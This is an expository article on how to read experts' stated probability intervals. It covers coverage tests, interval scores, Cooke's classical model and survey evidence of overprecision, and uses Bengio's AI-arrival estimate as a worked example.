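# Interpreting the ranges that expert panels state for uncertain quantities, and how often those ranges contain the truth

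## What a stated interval claims and how the claim is checked

An interval forecast gives a lower and an upper bound for an unknown quantity, with a probability that the truth lies between them. Public bodies and researchers ask experts for such intervals when a decision cannot wait for data, on subjects such as the future of coral reefs and ground movement under a nuclear waste repository. The record of these intervals is poor, and Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that ranges that should contain the truth nine times in ten can contain it as little as half the time. Readers usually have to interpret such a range before the answer is known.

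In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave an interval for the arrival of human-level AI. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, dropped an earlier estimate of decades to centuries and replaced it with "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". Counted from 2023, that is 2028 to 2043. The stated level, meaning the probability the expert attaches to the interval, is 90%. The width, upper bound minus lower bound, is 15 years. (Widths need a common scale before anyone compares them across questions: 15 years is a lot for the date of the next election and very little for the date of the next ice age.)

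A quantile is the value below which the outcome will fall with a given probability. If Bengio meant to leave equal chances on both sides, then 2028 is the 5% quantile and 2043 is the 95% quantile. He would then be giving a 5% chance that human-level AI comes before 2028 and a 5% chance that it comes after 2043 or never. Statisticians call such an interval central. Bengio did not say how the remaining 10% splits, and experts often don't. The split doesn't affect whether the interval contains the truth, but some scoring methods depend on it.

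Coverage, also called the hit rate, is the share of a set of intervals that contain the truth. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes the calculation, which scores each interval 1 if it contains the truth and 0 if it doesn't, then averages the scores. An expert is calibrated if coverage equals the stated level over many questions. Overprecision is the habit of giving intervals too narrow for one's accuracy, so that coverage falls short of the stated level. Researchers usually measure it with questions they know the answers to, such as the length of the Nile, an example from Moore and Healy. They ask many people for a 90% interval on each of many such questions and count how many intervals contain the answer.

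### Stated intervals and statistical confidence intervals

The 95% confidence intervals common in scientific articles look like Bengio's range but have a different meaning. A statistician computes a confidence interval from a sample by a fixed procedure, and the 95% describes that procedure. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) define a 95% procedure as one whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Jerzy Neyman, who invented the method in the 1930s, asked whether one could say that a single computed interval contains the truth with that probability, and wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative."

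Morey and colleagues use a deliberately silly procedure to show that how often a procedure succeeds can differ from the chance that a particular interval is right. You draw two numbers from a population whose mean you want to know. If the first is larger, you state an interval from minus infinity to infinity; otherwise you state an empty interval. Half of all such intervals contain the mean, so this is a valid 50% procedure. But nobody who has seen the interval would give it a 50% chance of being right, because the infinite interval always contains the mean and the empty one never does.

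People with statistical training often mistake a confidence interval for a range that contains the true value with the stated probability. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) found this mistake often in a review of 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers. To get an interval that can be read this way, the analyst must add assumptions about which values were plausible before the data came in, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains. The result is called a Bayesian or credible interval.

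An expert's stated interval gives a probability that the truth lies in that particular range, which is how people often misread a confidence interval. Bengio, for example, was putting a probability on one event, and could base it on everything Bengio knew or suspected. If a statistician's assumptions hold, mathematics fixes in advance how often the procedure's confidence intervals will contain the truth. An expert's intervals have no such guarantee, so the only way to find out how often a person's 90% ranges contain the truth is to compare them with outcomes.

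The width of either kind of interval can mislead, as Morey and colleagues illustrate with a lost submarine. It is 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch exactly in the middle. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length, and the rescuers use the stretch between them as their interval for the hatch's position. The bubbles come up on opposite sides of the hatch half the time, so this is a 50% confidence procedure. But no bubble can rise more than 5 metres from the hatch, so the closer together the bubbles are, the narrower the interval is and the less the rescuers know about where the hatch is. If the bubbles surface 2 metres apart, at 4 and 6 metres on the rescuers' scale, the hatch may lie anywhere between 1 and 9, and the interval covers only a quarter of that range. Among all cases with bubbles 2 metres apart, the interval contains the hatch 25% of the time. When the bubbles are more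 than 5 metres apart, it always does.

*Confidence as Forecast* (Lee, 2026) uses the same submarine to defend a softer reading of confidence intervals. Someone who has to bet on whether a particular 95% interval contains the truth, and who knows only the procedure that produced it, does best to say 95%. Any other fixed answer does worse on average, including Neyman's policy of simply asserting that the interval contains the truth. But a bettor who knows how an interval's width relates to its chance of being right should use that knowledge, and say 25% when the bubbles are 2 metres apart. Lee and Morey's group agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what the word "confidence" entitles people to claim. The arithmetic shows that whether a narrow interval signals good knowledge depends on how the interval was produced. This can be worked out from geometry for the bubbles, but only data can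 establish it for experts.

### Why one outcome settles little

A single outcome cannot show whether an expert is calibrated. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, a year before the lower bound of Bengio's 90% interval, he could still be perfectly calibrated, because a calibrated expert's 90% intervals miss one time in ten. An arrival in 2035 would fall inside the interval, but an expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time would also have had an even chance of being right.

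A single outcome carries some information about an expert's true coverage but comes nowhere near settling it. Suppose a reader thinks that coverage is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. One hit should raise the reader's probability of 90% coverage from 50% to 64%, and one miss should lower it from 50% to 17%. Dharmarathne's doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Statistical Aspects of Expert Elicited Experiments* (University of Melbourne, 2020), describes calibration as a property "over the long run" and notes that the hit rate on any short list of questions varies by chance.

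Analysts therefore test experts on seed questions, whose answers the analysts already know or soon will. Dharmarathne describes a common way to interpret the results, which treats the hit rate as the expert's true coverage. Under this interpretation, an expert who gives ten 80% intervals is perfectly calibrated if eight contain the truth, 20% overconfident if six do, and 10% underconfident if nine do. But an expert whose true coverage is exactly 80% will get exactly eight hits in ten only 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, analysts who use this interpretation will wrongly judge the expert to be miscalibrated.

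A more forgiving rule runs into the opposite trouble. Suppose an analyst asks for 90% intervals and accepts any expert with at least 80% hits. If the questions are independent of one another, the chances of passing are these:

| True coverage of the expert's 90% intervals | 8 or more hits in 10 | 16 or more hits in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% |
| 50% | 5% | under 1% |

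Ten questions are enough to identify most experts whose intervals contain the truth only half the time. They are far too few to distinguish a calibrated expert from one who misses three times as often as stated. The calibrated expert has a 93% chance of passing, but the other still has a 38% chance, which falls to about 25% with twenty questions.

### How many questions a test needs

Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, calculated how many questions a proper test would need. They started with a test many studies use, which counts an expert as calibrated only if the hit rate exactly equals the stated level. A calibrated expert becomes less likely to pass this test as questions are added. At the 90% level, such an expert has a 39% chance of getting exactly 9 hits in 10, a 29% chance of 18 in 20, and a 13% chance of 90 in 100. With some numbers of questions,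 such as 16, nobody can pass, because 90% of 16 is 14.4.

They proposed an equivalence test instead, which reverses the burden of proof. The analyst assumes that the expert is not calibrated and drops that assumption only on strong evidence that true coverage is within 5 percentage points of the stated level. An expert whose true coverage is at the edge of that band or outside it should pass at most 5% of the time. The test requires a very large number of questions. For 90% intervals, it identifies calibrated experts more often than the direct comparison only from about 80 questions. With 80 or fewer, no number of hits guarantees a pass, and the best possible result is a borderline score, where a random draw decides. With 100 questions, only a score of exactly 91 passes outright. With 250, any score from 223 to 231 does, but an expert whose true coverage is exactly 90% still has only about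 a 60% chance of scoring in that range.

Real exercises use far fewer seed questions than this. Dharmarathne and colleagues consider 10 to 30 realistic, and they tried both tests on two studies of that size. In a study on the future of the Great Barrier Reef, the experts had 13 seed questions. Three experts whose 80% intervals had hit rates of 69%, 75% and 77% failed both tests. In a study for a Japanese programme to bury radioactive waste, 21 experts gave 90% intervals for 16 questions. The two best experts had 14 and 12 hits, and neither passed.

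A perfectly calibrated expert will get 14 or fewer hits out of 16 nearly half the time, so those failures are not evidence of bad calibration. The best Japanese result is what we would expect from such an expert, but it could also have come from the luckiest of 21 mediocre ones. The evidence was clearer in the reef study, where one expert's 90% intervals contained the truth 5 times in 13. A calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tries. Small tests can therefore expose gross overprecision, which is common enough to make them worth running, but they cannot establish that an expert is well calibrated.

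The experts in the reef data also chose their own confidence level for each question, and a hit rate means little unless all the intervals have the same level. Analysts therefore commonly stretch or shrink each interval around the expert's best guess, in proportion to the change in level. For example, if the best guess is 2035, a 60% interval from 2030 to 2045 becomes a 90% interval from mid-2027 to 2050. The expert never stated that wider interval and might not have agreed to it.

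All these figures also depend on the questions being independent, which is a reasonable assumption for questions about rivers and battles. When every question is about the progress of one technology, a single surprise can leave the truth outside many intervals at once, so thirty questions may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Nor do a hundred experts answering the same question provide a hundred independent tests.

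### Scoring width and misses together

Coverage is also easy to fake. An expert could answer nine questions with a range from zero to infinity and the tenth with a range that is certainly wrong. Coverage would be exactly 90%, but the reader would have learned nothing. The usual requirement, as *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* puts it, is therefore that intervals be as narrow as possible while keeping their stated level of coverage.

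The interval score combines the two demands in one number. In the form that Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) use in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, it is

$$\text{score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times d$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds, $\alpha$ is the probability the expert leaves outside the interval, and $d$ is the distance by which the truth falls outside, which is zero for a hit. Lower is better. For a 90% interval $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each year by which the truth lies outside adds 20 points, while each year of width adds one.

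Take an event that happens in 2027. The interval 2030–2040 is 10 years wide and misses by 3 years, so it scores 10 + 20 × 3 = 70. The interval 2025–2050 is 25 years wide and contains the truth, so it scores 25. Had the event come in 2035, the narrow interval would have won. Bengio's range falls between the two in both cases:

| 90% interval | Width | Score if the event comes in 2027 | Score if it comes in 2035 |
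|---|---|---|---|
| 2030–2040 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| 2028–2043 | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| 2025–2050 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With the factor $2/\alpha$, experts get their best expected score by stating the bounds they believe. An expert giving a 90% interval might wonder whether to move the upper bound out by a year. The move adds one point to the penalty for certain, but saves about 20 points if the truth lies beyond the bound. It is worth making as long as the expert sees more than a 5% chance that the truth lies out there, so the best place for the bound is the expert's own 95% quantile. The same reasoning puts the lower bound at the 5% quantile. Statisticians call such a score proper, meaning that a forecaster cannot expect to gain by reporting anything except what he or she believes. The formula assumes a central interval, which leaves 5% on each side, so it is not quite the right score for an expert who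 honestly puts all of the leftover 10% on one side.

Forecasters of epidemics use the score routinely. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked each team for intervals at eleven levels, and Bracher and colleagues describe how to combine the eleven scores into a weighted average. Because the score is a sum, an analyst can also see whether a forecast did badly because its intervals were wide or because they missed, and on which side the misses fell. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) presents a similar score for teaching people to state better intervals. The trainee starts each question with a fixed number of points and loses some for width and more for a miss. Before points are deducted, a division puts feet and metres, or years and dollars, on a common scale. Without a step like this,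 the questions with the largest numbers dominate any average. Bracher and colleagues saw a similar problem in epidemic forecasting, where scores for forecasts further ahead vary more and can outweigh the rest.

A single interval score depends on luck as much as a single hit does. The wide interval scores better than the narrow one in 2027 but worse in 2035, and neither year alone shows which expert had the better judgement.

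### What is left when coverage is poor or unknown

Coverage and the interval score can be calculated only from known outcomes, and a reader of Bengio's forecast may have to wait until 2043 to learn the outcome. Until then, the reader can at best look up how the same expert, or similar experts, did on other questions, and will often find that they did badly.

Coverage alone does not show whether the widths of an expert's intervals separate firmer estimates from shakier ones. Suppose an expert's errors follow the bell curve and every 90% interval is exactly half as wide as it should be. Coverage will be about 59%, but where one interval is twice as wide as another, the typical error will also be twice as large, so the reader can still tell which estimates are firmer. A second expert might give every interval the same width, whatever the question, and also have 59% coverage. Those widths would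 not help the reader tell which estimates are firmer.

There are three answers to what a reader can take from a range when its coverage is known to be poor or cannot yet be checked. The first is that the range is a probability statement and should be used as one, provided that analysts elicit it carefully and test the expert first. The way they ask can affect the result. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) reduced overprecision by making people consider every possible outcome. The second answer is that experts sincerely mean their 90% but give too little probability to values outside the ones they favour, so the reader should widen the range before using it. The third is that experts give a range narrow enough to be useful and accept a good chance of being wrong, so the reader should treat it as an informative guess and pay little attention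 to the 90%.

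## The view that an interval is a probability, to be elicited with care and tested

The main reason for taking an expert's 90% literally is that some decisions depend on probabilities. Someone deciding how high to build a dyke must weigh the cost of another metre against the chance of a flood, and a range with no probability attached is little help. Defenders of the literal reading blame poor coverage on how analysts ask for the ranges and on the use of untested experts, and they think analysts can correct both. The US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' probabilities in 1976 but dropped them a few years later for lack of validation, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*.

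### Asking for the range differently

Analysts usually fix the stated level in advance. They ask for a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and tell the expert that the limits should enclose the truth with, say, 80% probability. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let the experts choose the level themselves, in four steps:

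1. Give the lowest realistic value.
2. Give the highest realistic value.
3. Give a best guess.
4. Say how confident you are that the truth lies between the two limits.

An expert who judges at the fourth step that the range has only a 60% chance of containing the true value can say so. Under the usual format, the same expert would have to work out how far to widen the range to reach 80%.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the procedure in three studies. Groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious diseases, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Over the three studies, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). They call this a substantial improvement on earlier research, though that research used different experts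 and questions. In the second and third studies, which allow a fairer comparison, the four steps reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more than the three-number format did. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be large or close to zero.

Earlier experiments suggest why the format might help. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reviews several of them. Soll and Klayman found that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% interval than when they gave its two bounds separately, perhaps because separate questions make people search their memory twice. Teigen and Jørgensen found less overprecision when people could choose their own confidence level for a range. Overconfidence was 44 to 67 percentage points when people produced a range for a preset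 confidence level, and 12 to 39 points when they judged how likely a range was to be right.

Many analysts also believe that experts should give the limits before the best guess, so that the guess doesn't pull the limits toward it. Mandel and colleagues tested this by asking members of the public in Canada and the United States to estimate percentages, such as the share of other participants who had petted a cat in the last three days. Half gave their best guess first and half gave it last. The order made no difference to the calibration of the ranges, and in eight of nine tests it made no significant difference to the accuracy of the best guesses. So if the four steps do help, the benefit probably comes from the last one.

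Analysts can also supply the range themselves, so that the expert only has to judge the probability that it contains the truth. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, observe that people's probability judgements are often fairly realistic, but that people are extremely overconfident when they produce ranges. Two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) compared the two tasks using the same intervals, and overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the intervals instead of producing them.

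This result suggests that people do have reasonable probabilities in mind that they don't express when asked the usual question. But it also means that a person can give a range as a 90% interval and then, when asked how likely that same range is to contain the truth, give a much lower probability. A reader who sees only the published 90% has the less accurate of the two numbers. The format also requires the analyst to choose a range to ask about, and the choice may hint at the answer.

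Dividing all possible values into bins avoids the hint. In the experiments by Haran and colleagues, participants gave a probability for each bin, and the analyst could then work out an interval at any confidence level. Suppose a biologist predicts the percentage of a reef that live coral will cover, using bins of ten points. She puts 5% on the bin from 0 to 10, then 20%, 35%, 25% and 10% on the next four, and 5% on the bin from 50 to 60. Her 90% interval runs from 10 to 50, although she never had to name a bound. In all three experiments this method reduced overprecision significantly, however wide the range and however fine the bins. Hu and Simmons (2023) explain this in much the same way as the benefit of asking about each bound separately.

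Bins suit percentages better than dates, because a question about when something will happen needs a last bin for "later or never". An expert who puts more than 5% in that bin has given a central 90% interval with no upper bound. This may accurately describe the expert's belief, but it can't be printed as a range in a summary.

People can also correct their own ranges as they make them. In 1969 Alpert and Raiffa reported that people's 50% ranges contained only 33% of the true values. Telling people to widen their ranges is risky, since some will already have done so. In December 2025 a statistician proposed that people instead start with a deliberately naive range, using a best guess and reasonable limits without much thought about probability, and then stretch it by a fixed factor. On a bell curve, going from 33% to 50% coverage means making the range about 1.5 times as wide. A 95% interval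 is three times as wide as the 50% interval. For quantities that can't be negative, the stretching is done by ratios instead of differences.

The statistician tried it on the career passing yards of the American footballer Tom Brady. The naive range was 20,000 to 100,000, and the stretched one was 13,000 to 150,000. Both contained the answer, 89,214. One example doesn't show that the method works, and the factor of 1.5 is right only if people are as overprecise as Alpert and Raiffa's subjects, which not everyone is. Budescu and Du, whose work Mandel and colleagues also review, found that people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right and their 50% intervals were too wide.

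Practice with feedback also helps. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), forecasters were overconfident at first but improved significantly once they saw their results. They improved mostly by learning to judge the noise in the series they were forecasting, not merely by giving very wide ranges.

Better questions therefore reduce overprecision in most of these experiments, but coverage is still about 12 points short in the best evidence from working experts. Someone reading a published range cannot change the question, but can still ask whether anyone tested the experts.

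### How Cooke's classical model scores experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-known system for testing experts and using the results. It weights each expert according to their answers to seed questions. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the calculation.

The analyst begins by collecting seed questions, usually 10 to 15. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, advise that these should call on the same knowledge as the questions of interest, in a similar format, and should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that an expert could form no judgement. Ideally they concern the future. A seed question from a study of food poisoning in the United States shows the type. Inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for Salmonella in 2016; how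 many were positive? (The answer is 200.)

For every question, each expert states 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

The calibration score measures how far the actual shares are from these. Let $N$ be the number of seed questions, $p_i$ the expected share for bin $i$, and $s_i$ the share of true answers that fell there. The test statistic is

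$$2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The statistic is zero when the observed shares match the expected shares exactly, and it grows as they diverge. For a calibrated expert, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability, under that distribution, that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

Take an expert who answers 20 seed questions, with five true answers in each bin. Each observed share is 0.25, so the statistic is

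$$2 \times 20 \times \left(2 \times 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.05} + 2 \times 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.45}\right) \approx 20.4$$

and the calibration score is about 0.0001. This expert's 90% intervals contain the truth half the time. The score falls steeply on the way there:

| True answers in the four bins | Coverage of the 90% intervals | Test statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 90% | 0 | 1 |
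| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 80% | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 70% | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 60% | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 50% | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

The score also detects a bias that coverage misses. If the counts were 1, 18, 0 and 1, coverage would be a perfect 90%, but the expert's median would be too high on 19 of the 20 questions. The calibration score would be about 0.00002.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst chooses a span wide enough to hold every expert's quantiles and the true answer, with a margin at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's probabilities are than an even spread over that span. If the expert gives bin $i$ a probability $p_i$, and the bin takes up a fraction $w_i$ of the span, the score for one question is $\sum p_i \ln (p_i / w_i)$. On a span from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while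 quantiles of 45, 50 and 55, an interval a quarter as wide, score 1.76.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score. Suppose the expert with 50% coverage gives the narrow quantiles on every question, while a colleague with 80% coverage gives the wide ones. On information alone, the first would get about three times the weight of the second. Multiplying by calibration gives the narrow expert a weight of 0.0002 and the wide one 0.34, about 1,400 times as much. Narrow ranges add almost nothing to an expert's weight unless coverage is good, and they matter mainly in choosing between experts who are about equally well calibrated. Cooke intended that nobody should take a narrow range as a sign of knowledge until the expert's record has justified it.

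Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Without some cut-off, experts could not be sure of getting their best long-run score by stating what they believe. The analyst takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions and can score it on the seed questions in the same way as an individual expert's answers. The theory doesn't specify the cut-off, so the analyst tries different values and keeps the one that gives the best-scoring average.

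The selection can be drastic. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. In 12 of them, including the Japanese radioactive waste study with its 21 experts, the preferred version of the method gave the same result as the single best expert. Cooke says that experts who receive no weight have not been rejected, because the others already capture what they had to contribute.

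The preferred version sets weights separately for each question, so that experts count for less where they give wide ranges. It should beat fixed weights if experts give narrower ranges on questions they know more about. In the scores that Colson and Cooke list for the 33 studies, it did better than fixed weights in 14, worse in six and the same in 13. This is weak support for weighting by width, because giving more weight to narrow ranges narrows the combined range, and so raises its information score, even if the experts who gave them do not know more about the question. The calibration score, which does not get this automatic increase, rose in eight studies and fell in five.

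### Whether the weights work on new questions

In the 33 studies, the best expert on a panel typically had a calibration score hundreds of thousands of times that of the worst. Cooke and colleagues later found that about three-quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies scored below 0.05. A calibrated expert would score that low only about one time in twenty. They see this as the case for testing experts, since weighting a panel's members equally gives most of the weight to people whose probabilities are wrong.

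Equal weighting is nevertheless hard to beat. It needs no seed questions, and averaging the distributions of experts who disagree produces a wide combined range, which makes up for much of their individual overprecision. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but that is to be expected because the comparison used the same seed questions that analysts had used to set the weights. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method does on questions not used to set the weights.

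Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested the result on the missing question. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of these results and confirmed them, but proposed a different test. He split the seed questions of 13 studies in two, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of doing so well by chance at 0.0012, although the two comparisons from each study are not fully independent because they involve the same experts.

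Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, the other 20%, and the coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined probability of tails is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining nine tosses are four times as likely under the first expert's probabilities as under the second's. The first expert therefore gets four times the weight, and the combined probability of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores this forecast on the tail that was left out. Leaving out a head lowers the probability of heads in the same way. Over all ten tosses, the likelihood of the results falls to about 1% of its value under equal weights. The bias is real, but the example is extreme,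 with two opposite experts and a weighting rule simpler than Cooke's.

Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, also left out one question at a time. A year earlier they had found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but with 40 studies they no longer found one. Cooke replied that many numbers in their earlier paper did not match the published ones, and that in six cases he could not tell which study they had used. Eggstaff and colleagues then tried every way of dividing the seed questions in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45.

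Colson and Cooke corrected some small errors in Eggstaff's code and ran it on their 33 newer studies. They chose to set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and test them on the other 20%. With ten seed questions, that means using eight to predict the other two, in all 45 possible ways, and averaging the results. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, but the margin varied widely. The performance-weighted score was over seven times the equal-weighted score in a study of errors by flight crews, and less than half of it in a study of surgical procedures. By 2020 Cooke and colleagues had 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

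Performance weights win because they produce narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, equal weights had the better average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43, but performance weights more than made up for this with higher information scores. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval. Cooke and colleagues call the loss of calibration modest.

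The loss of calibration may be larger than it looks, because a test on two questions can hardly detect overprecision. Under Cooke's formula, a perfectly calibrated forecast would average a calibration score of about 0.56 on two-question tests, and one whose 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time would average about 0.26. Halving the width of the intervals would nearly make up for that difference in the combined score. If every test had two questions, and the true answers fell evenly on either side of the medians, average calibration scores of 0.54 and 0.43 would correspond to coverage of roughly 88% and 75%. The 42 wins are good evidence that testing experts yields much narrower ranges with some loss of calibration, but they don't establish that a performance-weighted 90% range will contain the truth 90% of the time.

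Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected more basically that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because reliable and valid measures of expertise are so difficult to construct. A reply in the same journal, also listed as *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), pointed out that they had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe responded with *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), arguing in its subtitle that only experiments can settle the matter.

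Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether the differences between experts are due to luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. Shuffling spreads the bad answers across the whole panel, so a panel with a few reliably good members should have a higher average calibration score before shuffling than after. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel would beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck alone could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

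This largely answers the doubt about reliability, since experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others in the same session. It doesn't show that they will do well on the questions of interest, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that something peculiar to the seed questions could explain the pattern. Hemming and colleagues applied performance weights to the forecasts of 58 experts on the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that the weights can improve a panel's judgement but are not guaranteed to. For them, the main benefit is that the analyst can check whichever method he or she uses to combine the experts' forecasts.

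There is also some evidence that using experts' ranges improves the best guess. Across 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues compared the plain average of the experts' medians with the median of their combined distribution. The plain average's typical error was 1.46 times that of the equal-weighted combination and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted one. On the Salmonella question, the average of 48 medians was 533, while both combinations came close to the true value of 200. Defenders of the literal reading can fairly say that the ranges contained information that the best guesses lacked. But part of the gain arises because a few very high guesses can raise an average a lot while hardly changing the median of a combined distribution.

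### Seed questions for events decades away

This approach depends on seed questions that resemble the questions of interest. Researchers can rarely check the resemblance because, as Colson and Cooke note, they rarely observe the quantities of interest. The problem is greatest for forecasts decades ahead.

The classical model weights experts by their answers to seed questions. In a 2018 study that used it to forecast how ice sheets will respond to warming, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, and Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on the best questions took longer than writing them. When they repeated the weighting with each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. The choice of a few seed questions could therefore determine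 which scientist's view of the coming century a reader gets.

For a forecast like Bengio's, an analyst could use seed questions about the past or about the next year or two. Questions about the past are quick to score, but AI experts already know the main events, and obscure details would mostly test their memory. Cooke and colleagues suggest asking about measurements already made but not yet published, which solves this problem where such measurements exist. Questions about the near future, such as the best score on a given test by a given date, are closer to the real task. They show whether an expert follows the field and can express uncertainty about it in numbers, and they would reveal ranges that are far too narrow.

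Good results on them would be much harder to interpret. Next year's test scores depend mostly on trends already under way, while the arrival of human-level AI by 2043 also depends on whether those trends last. An expert can therefore be well calibrated about test scores and still be badly wrong about human-level AI. The best-known success in picking forecasters by their record has the same limit. The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency with the help of superforecasters, people it had selected for their accuracy in earlier rounds. But the tournament's questions usually resolved within 12 months, according to Hanea, McBride and colleagues, who ran one of the competing teams (*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*).

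An analyst could set seed questions that resolve in one, three and five years and check whether coverage falls as the horizon lengthens. Steady coverage would be some reason to trust ranges that extend further. However, the five-year answers take five years to arrive, and Bengio's range begins five years after he stated it. Anyone who wants to use the range before then, and to take its 90% literally, has to assume that short-run accuracy carries over to the long run.

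## The view that stated intervals are too narrow and should be widened

Someone reading a published range usually cannot question the expert again, and often nobody has tested that expert on seed questions. Supporters of widening argue that experts' ranges are too narrow so regularly that a reader can simply move the bounds apart and use the result as a probability statement. This works only if past shortfalls predict future ones. An average shortfall is no help if some experts need no correction and others need a huge one.

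### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

When people give 90% intervals, typically only 40% to 60% of the true values fall inside, according to Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*. Much of the research behind such figures used general knowledge questions, so it might not apply to experts working in their own field. Brown (2019), in *Eliciting Expert Opinion in Acquisition Cost and Schedule Estimating*, pooled 17 surveys in which business and engineering professionals gave about 21,000 ranges for quantities related to their work:

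| Level requested | Ranges that contained the truth | Number of ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 1,600 |
| 80% | 33% | 11,600 |
| 90% | 45% | 5,200 |
| 95% | 31% | 2,610 |
| 100% | 36% | 290 |

Coverage fell below the stated level in every survey. In the eight surveys that used 90% ranges, coverage was between 36% and 58%. The 95% ranges did worse than the 90% ones, possibly because different people answered different questions in each row.

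All the 80% ranges in the table come from a survey of finance chiefs, most of them at American companies. Every quarter, researchers at Duke University ask them to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Each finance chief gives an expected return, a low value that they see a 1-in-10 chance of the return falling below, and a high value that they see a 1-in-10 chance of it exceeding. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed 13,346 of these forecasts from 2001 to 2011. The 80% ranges contained the actual return 36.3% of the time, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the record to 2017 and found that 31.5% of the ranges over the whole period contained the actual return.

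The finance chiefs' best guesses averaged about 5.0%, and the market returned about 5.0%. But their ranges were 14.3 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of yearly returns since 1950 spans 40.6 points. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that much too narrow should contain the truth about 35% of the time, which is close to what happened. Widening therefore suits this kind of case best, because narrowness alone accounts for most of the misses, and ranges 2.8 times as wide would have been about right.

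The finance chiefs didn't widen their own ranges enough after a miss. Boutros and colleagues followed individuals from one forecast to the next and found that those whose range had missed widened the next one by only 2 points. They widened it by 3 points after the first miss and not at all by the ninth. Those with the worst record over their first four forecasts responded least.

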